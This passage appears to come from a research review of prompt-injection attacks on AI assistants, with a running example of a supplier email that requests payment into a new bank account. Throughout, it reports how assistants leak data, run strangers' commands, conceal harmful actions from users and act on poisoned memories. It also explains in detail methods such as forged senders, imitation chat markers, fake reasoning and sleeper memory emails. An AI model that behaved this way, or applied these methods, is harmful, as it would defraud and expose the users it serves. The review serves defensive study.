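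Zhang and colleagues built 853 tasks, with up to 12 levels, to test whether models could use such numbers. In about half of them, the model writes a short program while following style instructions, many of which conflict, such as one asking for two-space indents and another for four. The model passes only if the program works and follows the winning instruction on every point of style. The other tasks add similar conflicts to instructions from 46 real applications.

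Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 13 models, at 42.7%. The table compares four other models' results with their scores in McCauley and colleagues' tests. The two studies may have used different reasoning settings.

| Model | Many-tier tasks | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7% | 79.8% | 65.9% |
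| Grok 4.20 | 31.7% | 92.7% | 61.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was far better than Kimi K2.5 when instructions had two levels of priority, but hardly better when they had many. Being good at the short rankings that developers train for doesn't seem to make a model good at long ones.

The many-tier scores understate how often models follow individual instructions, because a single mistake fails the whole task. The tasks from real applications average about 13 winning instructions. A model that followed each one 93% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 40% of tasks with 13 such instructions.

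Zhang and colleagues showed that models have difficulty with the ranking itself. They compared tasks that had six priority levels and no conflicts with tasks that had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts, keeping constant the number of style instructions that models should follow after resolving any conflicts. Scores were between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points lower on the tasks with conflicts, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the high reasoning setting.

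The models also reacted to differences that should not have mattered. In a second version of the test, where higher numbers take priority, Zhang and colleagues changed the numbers slightly without changing their order. GPT-5.4's result changed on 16.4% of the coding tasks, although some of this may have been ordinary variation between runs.

With a system like this, an application could give the manager's emails a 3, the colleague's a 5 and the stranger's a 9, which would settle the date of the meeting. This would not be enough for the supplier thread, because Zhang and colleagues told the models to follow as many instructions as possible, so a model would follow a stranger's request if nothing conflicted with it. The message about the new account could easily be the only instruction in the mailbox about where to send the next payment. An inbox therefore also needs a level with no authority,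 like the one in OpenAI's ranking.

A single number also can't represent how a person's authority varies by subject. A colleague in accounts might have the final say on how to process an invoice but no authority over when the manager's team meets.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the application would assign privilege numbers correctly, and they did not test attacks. They warn that an attacker could write a high-privilege tag into hostile text.

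### Attackers who keep trying

A benchmark with fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers can try something else when they fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with help from several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute.

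Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had the assistant use tools in areas such as finance and healthcare, 15 had it work on code, and eight had it operate a computer through the screen. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the assistant would read. The attack had to make the assistant take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the reply to the user. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack, hidden in a marketing email, makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit that message from its summary.

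The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. They broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes came at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so the weakness isn't peculiar to one company's training.

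The conditions mostly favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they couldn't follow up within a conversation, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The harmful action was also always something the user would clearly not want, unlike a change to a supplier's bank details.

Developers publish newer figures in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that accompany their models. The Decoder reported results for several Claude models from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, including those on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gave OpenAI's August figures for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models.

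| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Each attempt | 3.77% |
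| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Each attempt | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Each attempt | 2.94% |

The two companies' figures aren't comparable because the companies used different attacks and counted success differently. Direct attacks by users had almost stopped working in OpenAI's tests. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack its other models, succeeded against Sol in only about 0.05% of direct attempts. Attacks in text that arrives through tools remain harder to stop, as they were for most of the models that McCauley and colleagues tested.

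Results also depend heavily on the task. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser-agent scenarios. For coding, Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's card for Fable 5, reported that 0.41% of adaptive attacks succeeded with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

Earlier in the year, VentureBeat reported a much wider gap between settings for Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding test, attackers never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

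Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than these: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Greater capability alone is a poor reason to expect the new models to resist injection better. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to injection, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in their competition, was highly capable.

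## How does a stranger's text come to look as if it came from someone trusted?

Even a model that ranked sources perfectly would make mistakes if it misidentified the source it was reading. In a mailbox, it has to infer the source from clues such as a familiar sender's name, a thread that is years old, or a mention of an invoice that few people know about. Trust inheritance occurs when an assistant trusts new text because of clues like these.

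Researchers have shown that an attacker can write from a trusted person's real account, make the assistant misread who sent a message, cite true details from earlier messages, or invent earlier messages. In the supplier thread, each of these four methods could end in the same request to pay into a new account, but the assistant would be mistaken about something different each time.

### A real account in the wrong hands

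If someone breaks into the supplier's email account, or the regular contact decides to steal from a customer, the new message still comes from the contact's address and is still part of the old thread. A system that lists the contact as a trusted source labels the message correctly, but the label gives no protection. Chang and colleagues define a source's label as the trust status that the system's own policy assigns to it, regardless of who wrote the message.

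*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed through trusted channels. It used 120 test cases for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and that can access their files and email. Each case was set in a realistic workplace with four or five colleagues. The assistant did about 45 turns of ordinary work before it encountered the attacker's text in a web page, an email from a trusted sender, or a skill file, which tells an assistant how to do a particular job. The user then asked for summaries, email drafts and checklists, which gave the assistant many chances to leak data or pass on false information.

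| Model running in OpenClaw | Skill file | Trusted email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |

Wei and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent programs. Across all seven combinations, attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time through skill files, 60.5% through trusted email and 38.4% through web pages. Some of the difference may come from the attacks themselves, because the researchers wrote and refined separate ones for each channel. The order of the channels can also change, as it did in a program called Nanobot, where emails worked against Sonnet 4.6 more often than skill files did (62.5% against 50.0%).

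A smaller experiment gives better evidence that familiarity matters, because it kept the attacker's content the same. Wei and colleagues took eight cases in which the attacker wanted Sonnet 4.6 to leak confidential data, and planted five identifiable pieces of fake data in each. When the workplace files named colleagues who matched the senders of the malicious emails, the assistant leaked all 40 pieces. When job titles replaced the names, it leaked 19.

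The assistant only matched a sender to a name it had already seen, so Wei and colleagues overstate the check when they conclude that the assistant relies heavily on "verifying" identity. An intruder in the supplier's account would pass the same check automatically.

Attacks also succeeded more often in longer conversations. In eight finance cases, the success rate rose from 50.0% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64 against Sonnet 4.6, and from 75.0% to 95.0% against GPT-5.1. Wei and colleagues think the assistant absorbs the team's habits and relationships as it works, which makes it more likely to follow instructions from sources it trusts. Longer conversations probably also contain more requests for documents that could leak something, so familiarity may not explain the whole increase.

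In one case, a message from the company's treasurer got the assistant to leak data, while a message from the chief financial officer, who is more senior, did not. Wei and colleagues infer that models consider whether a request fits the sender's job. This is sensible for ordinary mail, but a fraudulent announcement of a new bank account would pass the test if it came from the address of the supplier's regular contact, because that is the person who would announce a real one.

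Files can inherit trust too. Sonnet 4.6 ran a malicious script that had replaced an existing one, without inspecting it. When an equivalent script arrived as a new file, the model read it, traced what it did and refused to run it. Chang and colleagues demonstrate a similar weakness with a legitimate skill from OpenAI's curated collection. An attacker added instructions hidden in the file's ordinary view, and Claude loaded them with the rest of the skill. Outsiders' text can also persist in an assistant's working files and return in later sessions, a problem that SNU CompSec's *DualView* tries to address.

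AI agents may also trust one another too readily. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model it tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked for it, with no prompt injection needed. Models seemed to apply different standards to other agents than to people or ordinary tools. So if the supplier's message fooled a subagent, the main assistant might accept the subagent's recommendation more readily than it would the original email.

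How often the attacks succeeded depended heavily on the type of harm. In Wei and colleagues' cases, Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login details or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did so about 60% of the time. The attacks most like the supplier case substituted one destination for another. These attacks, and those that changed a configuration, succeeded 30–35% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 55–70% against the other models.

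To protect itself from an intruder in the contact's account, the company needs evidence from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, such as a phone call to a number it already had. Identifying senders better wouldn't help, because the assistant has identified the account correctly. Reading the message more closely might not help either, if the intruder has copied the contact's style and changed only the account number.

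### A forged sender

An attacker who can't get into a trusted person's account may still be able to make the assistant think that person has written. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. They divide everything the model receives in the same way as the parts of an email, according to who controls it:

- instructions, which come from the developer and the user
- trusted data, which a tool or the agent program generates itself, such as the sender field of an email
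- untrusted data, which outsiders can write, such as the body of an email

In the familiar kind of prompt injection, the model mistakes untrusted data for an instruction. In agent data injection, it mistakes untrusted data for trusted data. Choi and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, and let $\|$ mean that one piece of text is inside or attached to another. An injected instruction works if

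$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

and agent data injection works if

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

The left side is the same in both formulas and represents what the model does when the attacker's text is in the untrusted data, where the attacker put it. The right side represents what the model would do if that text were somewhere more privileged. The model behaves as if the user or developer had written the text in the first formula, and as if the mail service had supplied it in the second.

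In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, an attacker sends a single email from their own address. The mail service correctly records one message and one sender, but the model mistakes part of the body for a second email from somebody else. The sender field is good evidence for the mail service because the service follows exact rules about where each field begins and ends. A model infers those boundaries from patterns, so it can accept an imitation that ordinary software would treat as plain text.

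Choi and colleagues first tested this mistake by itself. They gave six models structured records, such as emails, calendar entries and comments, and asked simple questions like who had written the first comment. Without an attack, the models answered 81.2–84.8% of the questions correctly. Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro returned the attacker's false data in 31.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 43.3%, with the other four models in between. On text descriptions of web pages, the rates ranged from 33.3% to 100.0%.

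They then tested an agent running GPT-5.2 on a modified version of AgentDojo. With no defence beyond the model's own training, 0.2% of 935 injected instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 agent data injections. With existing defences added, injected instructions succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, but agent data injections still succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. The two sets of attacks had different goals, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, they suggest that a model can be very good at ignoring strangers' instructions and still be easily misled about who said what.

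Most of the defences failed because they were designed to detect something other than data injection. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions caught 326 of the 935 ordinary attacks and none of the 108 data injections. Another defence used a model to check whether each action served the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data injections and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the correct reason for only one of those referrals. The agent was still doing the user's task, so there was no change of purpose to detect.

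The only defence that stopped all the data injections tracked where each piece of data came from and restricted how the agent could use it. With this defence, the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% without it.

The attacks also worked on products that people use. In one demonstration, a programmer wants to fix an error discussed on a public page. Anyone can comment there, so the programmer tells a coding assistant to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer recommends. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all mistook part of a stranger's comment for a recommendation from the maintainer and were ready to run the stranger's command.

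By default, these assistants ask for approval before running commands, but the explanation they showed the user repeated their mistake and presented the command as the maintainer's fix. Choi and colleagues think a user would probably approve it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the problems the researchers reported.

A similar attack on the supplier thread wouldn't need access to anyone's account. Suppose the user says, "Only change their bank details if accounts has approved it." A stranger emails the thread, and the assistant misreads part of the message as an approval from the colleague in accounts. It believes the user's condition has been met and changes the details. Hierarchy training doesn't help here, because the assistant has obeyed only the user. But the mail program has an accurate list of who sent each message, and ordinary code could check it.

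### True details from earlier messages

A message is more convincing when it mentions details the recipient recognizes, such as last month's late delivery and the number of the unpaid invoice. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can read an ordinary conversation between a user and an assistant but can't change it. Later, the attacker places a single message where the assistant will read it, and cites something true from the conversation as a reason for a harmful request. For example, if the user mentioned a transfer that failed, the attacker can present a new transfer as the way to complete it.

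The researchers had a model write the conversations, basing them on existing customer-service and task dialogues that left something unresolved. They compared their attack with AgentDojo's standard one and with several stronger ones from earlier research. They also used another set of tests, InjecAgent, which covers directly harmful actions and data theft.

| Test | Standard attack | Best earlier attack | Attack citing true details |
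|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: banking | 52.3% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| AgentDojo: Slack | 20.6% | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| AgentDojo: travel | 20.0% | 36.0% | 37.5% |
| AgentDojo: workspace | 12.1% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| AgentDojo: overall | 20.3% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| InjecAgent: overall | 40.8% | 85.8% | 87.3% |

The paper's results table gives an overall attack success rate of 33.8% on AgentDojo. The abstract gives a success rate of 67.4%, but in the table that figure is the utility under attack, the share of the user's own tasks that the assistant still completed.

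The AgentDojo results in the table also cover only one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The same attack succeeded 11.2% of the time against GLM-5.1, 20.0% against MiniMax-M2.7 and 41.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Han and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models, so their results are weak evidence of how those models would do.

The attack was much better than the standard one but only slightly better than the best earlier one. Much of its advantage came from how it presented the request. In a separate comparison on AgentDojo, the basic attack succeeded 24.6% of the time, and adding a true detail raised this to 29.5%. Rewriting the request to seem more urgent or important, without adding a true detail, raised it to 38.0%. Doing both raised it to 44.6%.

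True details therefore added about five to seven percentage points in that comparison. When Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with five defences, adding details to the rewritten request increased the success rate with three and reduced it with the other two. They give no margins of error for these figures. The results make it plausible that accurate details help an attacker, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

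Accurate details are still some evidence that a request is genuine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 100 requests to change a supplier's bank account, 80 come from real suppliers, 15 from strangers who know little more than the supplier's name, and five from intruders who have read the thread. If everyone except the strangers quotes the latest invoice number, 85 requests will include it, and five of those will be fraudulent. The chance that a request is fraudulent therefore falls from 20% to about 6% if it has the right number.

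A second accurate detail from the same thread doesn't further reduce the chance that the message came from the intruders, and neither does a tenth, because intruders who have read the thread can quote them all. Each detail shows only that the writer had access to the thread. An assistant might easily mistake ten such details for ten independent reasons to trust the message.

The assistant could also search the thread for the invoice number, find that it is correct, and conclude that it has checked the request when it has checked only the invoice number. The new account number, which is the part that matters, appears nowhere else in the thread.

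A detail that only the real contact could know would be much stronger evidence of who wrote the message, but it still wouldn't give the contact authority over the company's payments. Han and colleagues make the same distinction about the failed transfer. A true record of the failure can help the assistant explain what went wrong, but it doesn't authorize the assistant to change who receives the money.

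### Conversations that never happened

An attacker who has never seen the real conversation can invent one. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) placed fabricated exchanges between a user and an assistant inside the text that a tool returned. In them, the user seemed to have already authorised the attacker's request. Some versions were in plain text, while others imitated the special markers that separate real turns in the model's input. The paper also tested the imitation markers on an instruction with no invented conversation.

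The table shows the average attack success rate for six open models.

| What the tool output contained | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| Invented conversation in plain text | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Instruction with imitation markers | 32.1% | 45.9% |
| Invented conversation with imitation markers | 39.0% | 52.3% |

Inventing a conversation in plain text made the attack more successful on one test and less successful on the other. The imitation markers made it more successful on both. Results varied widely by model. On InjecAgent, the invented conversation with imitation markers succeeded 88.3% of the time against Llama 4 Maverick and 16.9% against gpt-oss-120b.

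The method also works on some models released after these 2025 ones. It was the strongest earlier attack in Han and colleagues' comparison, where it succeeded 37.4% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 23.9% for the standard attack. Chang, Jun and Lee found that altered imitations of an application's markers worked too, so an application can't solve the problem just by deleting exact copies of its own markers from incoming text.

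The explanation may lie in how models represent the roles of different speakers. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model was assigning to each piece of text. They trained it on identical passages under different role labels, so it could learn only the labels' effect on that activity. They then labelled messages that people had sent to chatbots as tool output. Across four open models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76–88% that this text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. It should have identified the text as tool output if the models relied on the labels.

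This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, using the same command in many settings. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like a user's text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like a user's text. The models tested were small or medium-sized, and the largest models may be better at telling roles apart.

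Attackers can even fake the assistant's own thoughts. Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, and training teaches them to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues planted imitations of this reasoning in a web page that an agent had to summarise. Every model then sent out a private file in 56–70% of attempts, whereas all but one did so in at most 2% of attempts without the fake reasoning.

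In a related test with harmful chat requests, the success rate fell from 61% to 10% when the fake reasoning made the same argument but no longer sounded like the model. The quality of the argument mattered much less, since absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones.

An attacker can also invent things the assistant has supposedly done. In another of Choi and colleagues' demonstrations, a programmer asks a coding assistant to review a proposed software change and accept it if it is safe. The attacker's description of the change misleads the assistant into thinking it has already opened the code and found it harmless. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable and could accept malicious code they had never read.

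*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives an example from office email. The user asks an assistant to summarise a message from the human resources department about a training course. The attacker tries three versions of the message, and the one that works refers to an earlier statement, supposedly by the user, that such messages would receive automatic replies. The assistant writes the summary, but it also sends a reply confirming that the user's team will attend and asking the department to record the training as complete. It repeats the invented statement to the user as a fact.

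This is a single example, but it shows why false history is hard to deal with. Like the false claims in Gros and Gleave's grading tests, it contains no order for the model to reject. Wei and colleagues found something similar when they showed Sonnet 4.6 three warnings on web pages that looked alike. The model challenged the two that told it to change a record, although it repeated the attacker's false value in one of those challenges. It accepted the third, which only stated that two records didn't match, and put the false finding in a report for a senior manager.

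In the supplier thread, the message might say that the user agreed to the new account in an email on 3 March. The assistant can check this by looking in the user's sent mail, where an outsider normally can't add anything. It shouldn't rely on a copy of that email quoted at the bottom of the supplier's message, because the sender can edit quoted text.

If the message says that the user agreed by phone, the mailbox may contain nothing to confirm or disprove it, and the assistant would have to ask the user. The assistant would also have to ask the user if the message referred to something they had said earlier in a long session, in a part of the conversation the application had since dropped. The user may not remember either, especially if the supposed agreement was about something routine.

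## What happens when an assistant saves what it has read and relies on it later?

Many applications let an assistant save notes to use in later conversations. These notes make the assistant more useful, but a stranger's claim saved in them can look like the assistant's own knowledge weeks later.

Suppose the assistant reads the supplier thread and saves a note of the new bank account. Three weeks later, the user asks it to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The note is in the context window, but the fraudulent email it came from no longer is. The assistant pays the new account and, as far as it can tell, is following only the user's instructions.

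Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to save false or hostile content that influences later sessions. For example, an attacker emails an assistant to say that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the false address. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a similar attack.

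### Kinds of memory

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide long-term memory into facts, such as a user's preferences; experiences, which are records of past tasks and their outcomes; and procedures, which are steps to follow when a task recurs. They consider procedures the most serious target because a procedure directly controls what the assistant does.

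Applications also store and retrieve memories in different ways. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built an email assistant with four alternative designs.

| Design | What the application keeps | What the model sees later |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | Entries the assistant adds, usually when the user asks it to remember something | The whole list |
| Extracted facts | Facts that a second model picks out of each exchange | The ten most relevant facts |
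| Searchable records | Past conversations, cut into short passages | The eight passages closest to the user's message |
| Sliding window | The full history, until it no longer fits | The most recent part |

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex also keep memory in ordinary text files. Some load at the start of every session, and there may be others that the assistant opens only if they seem relevant.

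Dash and colleagues identify four ways for text to get into long-term memory:

1. The assistant comes across an instruction to save something.
2. The system prompt tells the assistant to save whatever seems relevant, and the assistant decides what qualifies.
3. The conversation ends or grows too long, and the assistant saves a summary of it.
4. The assistant finishes a task and writes up the steps as a procedure for next time.

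Only the first needs an explicit instruction to save. In the others, the model selects what to keep, and an outsider's email can influence that selection just because the model has read it.

### How a note loses its origin

An assistant might write "The supplier's latest email gives a new account number" in its notes. When it later shortens them, this could become "Supplier's account number", followed by the digits. The shorter version is just as useful if the email was genuine, but nothing in it suggests that anyone should check the number.

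*MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that an assistant may save an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original text is gone.

A note can also gain authority when the application retrieves it. An email first reaches the model as tool output, but Das and colleagues observe that applications often put saved text in the system prompt, which models give far more weight. Text from a stranger can therefore go from the lowest level of authority to nearly the highest without any principal approving it.

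Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that make memory poisoning possible. Two are in the model, which has trouble telling instructions from data and one source from another. Two are in the prompts, which often give vague criteria for saving and ask for summaries without distinguishing between sources. The other five are in the software. It doesn't check notes before saving them, mixes all sources in one context window, and lets outsiders trigger a summary by sending long texts. It also saves new procedures without inspecting them, and in some programs it keeps refining a procedure around any hostile step it contains.

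### From reading to acting

A poisoned memory does harm only if the assistant reads the hostile text, saves it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. In an invented example, the assistants of 100 companies read a fraudulent message about a supplier's bank account. Sixty of them save the new number. When the next invoice arrives, 30 of those 60 retrieve the note, and 12 of the 30 pay the thief. The overall success rate is

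$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.12$$

or 12%. Someone who saw only this figure might think that the assistants were fairly good at rejecting false information, when in fact most of them had saved it.

The 48 assistants that saved the number but haven't yet used it could still use it on later invoices. If each invoice carries the same 20% chance of a wrong payment (50% times 40%), and the invoices are independent, about 40 of the 100 companies will have paid the thief by the fifth invoice. If an apparently harmless software update made the assistants load all their notes in every session, retrieval would rise to 100% and the rate for a single invoice would double to 24%.

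*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages in 486 test cases involving shopping, travel and finance. Across five models, assistants saved the hostile content 77.4% of the time, retrieved it in 86.3% of those cases and acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where they retrieved it. The overall rate, from saving to acting, was 41.9%.

The overall success rate can be misleading. In the travel cases, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded only 7.5% of the time, yet the model saved the hostile content 85.0% of the time. It retrieved most of what it had saved but rarely acted on it. This small model may have been bad at using its notes. A user who replaced it with a more capable one would keep the same poisoned memory.

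Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6. They studied "sleeper" memories, which do nothing until a relevant task comes up. The attacker controls only a document that the user gives the assistant, and tries to make the assistant save a false statement about the user. The table shows results for memories meant to change how the assistant uses its tools, when the later task was related to the memory.

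| Model | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Multiplying Sonnet 4.6's three rates gives less than 4%, but nearly all of its protection comes from refusing to save the memory. If a false memory gets in another way, such as through notes the user imports from another assistant, Sonnet 4.6 acts on it more than half the time.

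Pulipaka and colleagues could measure this only because they tested the later stages separately, adding false memories to a store of ordinary ones. Otherwise, they would have had too few cases for Sonnet 4.6. When they combined the stages, attacks aimed at the assistant's actions succeeded between 3.0% and 66.0% of the time, depending on the model. False memories were much less dangerous when the later task was unrelated to them, with overall success rates of at most 5.0%. This offers little protection in the supplier case, because a request to pay the supplier would bring up a note about its bank account.

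### How easily do assistants save hostile text?

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases, to compare six classes of attack on two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. Both ran the model gpt-oss-120b. In the table, "followed" counts only cases in which the assistant had saved the hostile text.

| What the attacker relies on | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed | Hermes: saved | Hermes: followed |
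|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An instruction that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition, so that the text survives a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact that seems worth keeping | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
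| A hostile step in a task that becomes a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives overall success rates of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both programs used the same model, so the difference must come from the programs themselves. Hermes saves more readily, and it puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the assistant decides to.

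Pulipaka and colleagues also found that the program a model runs in affects how many false memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all of them in a setup modelled on OpenAI's own assistant, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude or Gemini.

In MPBench, hostile text from email, Slack and web pages arrived in a labelled block beside the user's request, and the assistant had been told to treat it as untrusted. This is an important difference from real use, where an assistant that fetches its own mail may get no such warning. The benchmark's results for one open model are also weak evidence of how the leading closed models would do.

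Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, used a more realistic delivery method. Their attack, MemGhost, is a single email sent to an ordinary inbox on a real mail server. The attacker can't see how the assistant reacts or try again. The researchers used 52 of their 108 cases to train a small model to write such emails, and tested it on the other 56.

An attack counted as a full success only if the assistant saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it at the time, and let it affect a later session. The researchers tested assistants that checked mail at the user's request and others that checked it on a schedule while the user was away.

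| Model | On a schedule: saved | On a schedule: full success | At user's request: saved | At user's request: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |
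| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |

MiniMax-M2.5 saved almost every false memory. Its rate at the user's request was low because it tended to print its private reasoning in its replies, which revealed the attack, and not because it was cautious. Zhang and colleagues worry that better-behaved models, which work quietly and reply briefly, could make this kind of attack harder to notice.

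These rates seem to contradict some other results. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique code in hostile text and tracked how far it travelled when one assistant saved a summary for another to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never saved the code in 20 attempts, whereas GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat saved it every time and the second assistant acted on it. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) reported that their early attempts to make coding assistants overwrite their own memory files didn't easily succeed.

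The most likely explanation is the quality of the attacks. Wang used undisguised instructions. Zhang and colleagues also tried five handwritten attacks, and none got GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 to save anything. An assistant can therefore resist crude attacks very well but do badly against an attacker who has practised on a similar assistant, much as Meta SecAlign resisted fixed attacks but not adaptive ones.

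MemGhost's tests start with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many such messages a spam filter would catch. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking the sender wouldn't solve the problem, because a message from a hijacked account would pass. The tests also don't cover what happens to a false memory over weeks of ordinary use.

### What a saved note can do later

Das and colleagues tested how long a planted memory lasts. In their Trojan Hippo attack, an email gets the assistant to save an instruction that has no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then sends the user's message to the attacker.

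After 100 ordinary sessions, the attack still succeeded 80–100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% of the time against GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory design. The success rate did not decline steadily over those sessions, although in some designs it varied a lot with the order of the sessions. The attacker had advantages a real one might lack, including knowledge of the system prompt and memory design and up to 40 rounds to improve the email. Without further tuning, attacks written for GPT-5-mini succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 when the memory held searchable records, but never when it held extracted facts.

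Gadgil and colleagues skipped the saving stage and planted three hostile rules directly in the memory files of Claude Code and Codex. This could happen if a user copied someone else's configuration file from the internet. The rules were to make new programs print the user's private security key, to install a software package with known vulnerabilities, and to recommend a particular credit card. The table shows how often the assistant followed each rule in ten trials.

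| Model | Expose the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each rule was in a different file, so we can't tell from the columns which kind of harm models resist best. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never exposed the key, but they usually installed the package, which looked like routine project setup. A bank account number in a note about a supplier would look just as routine.

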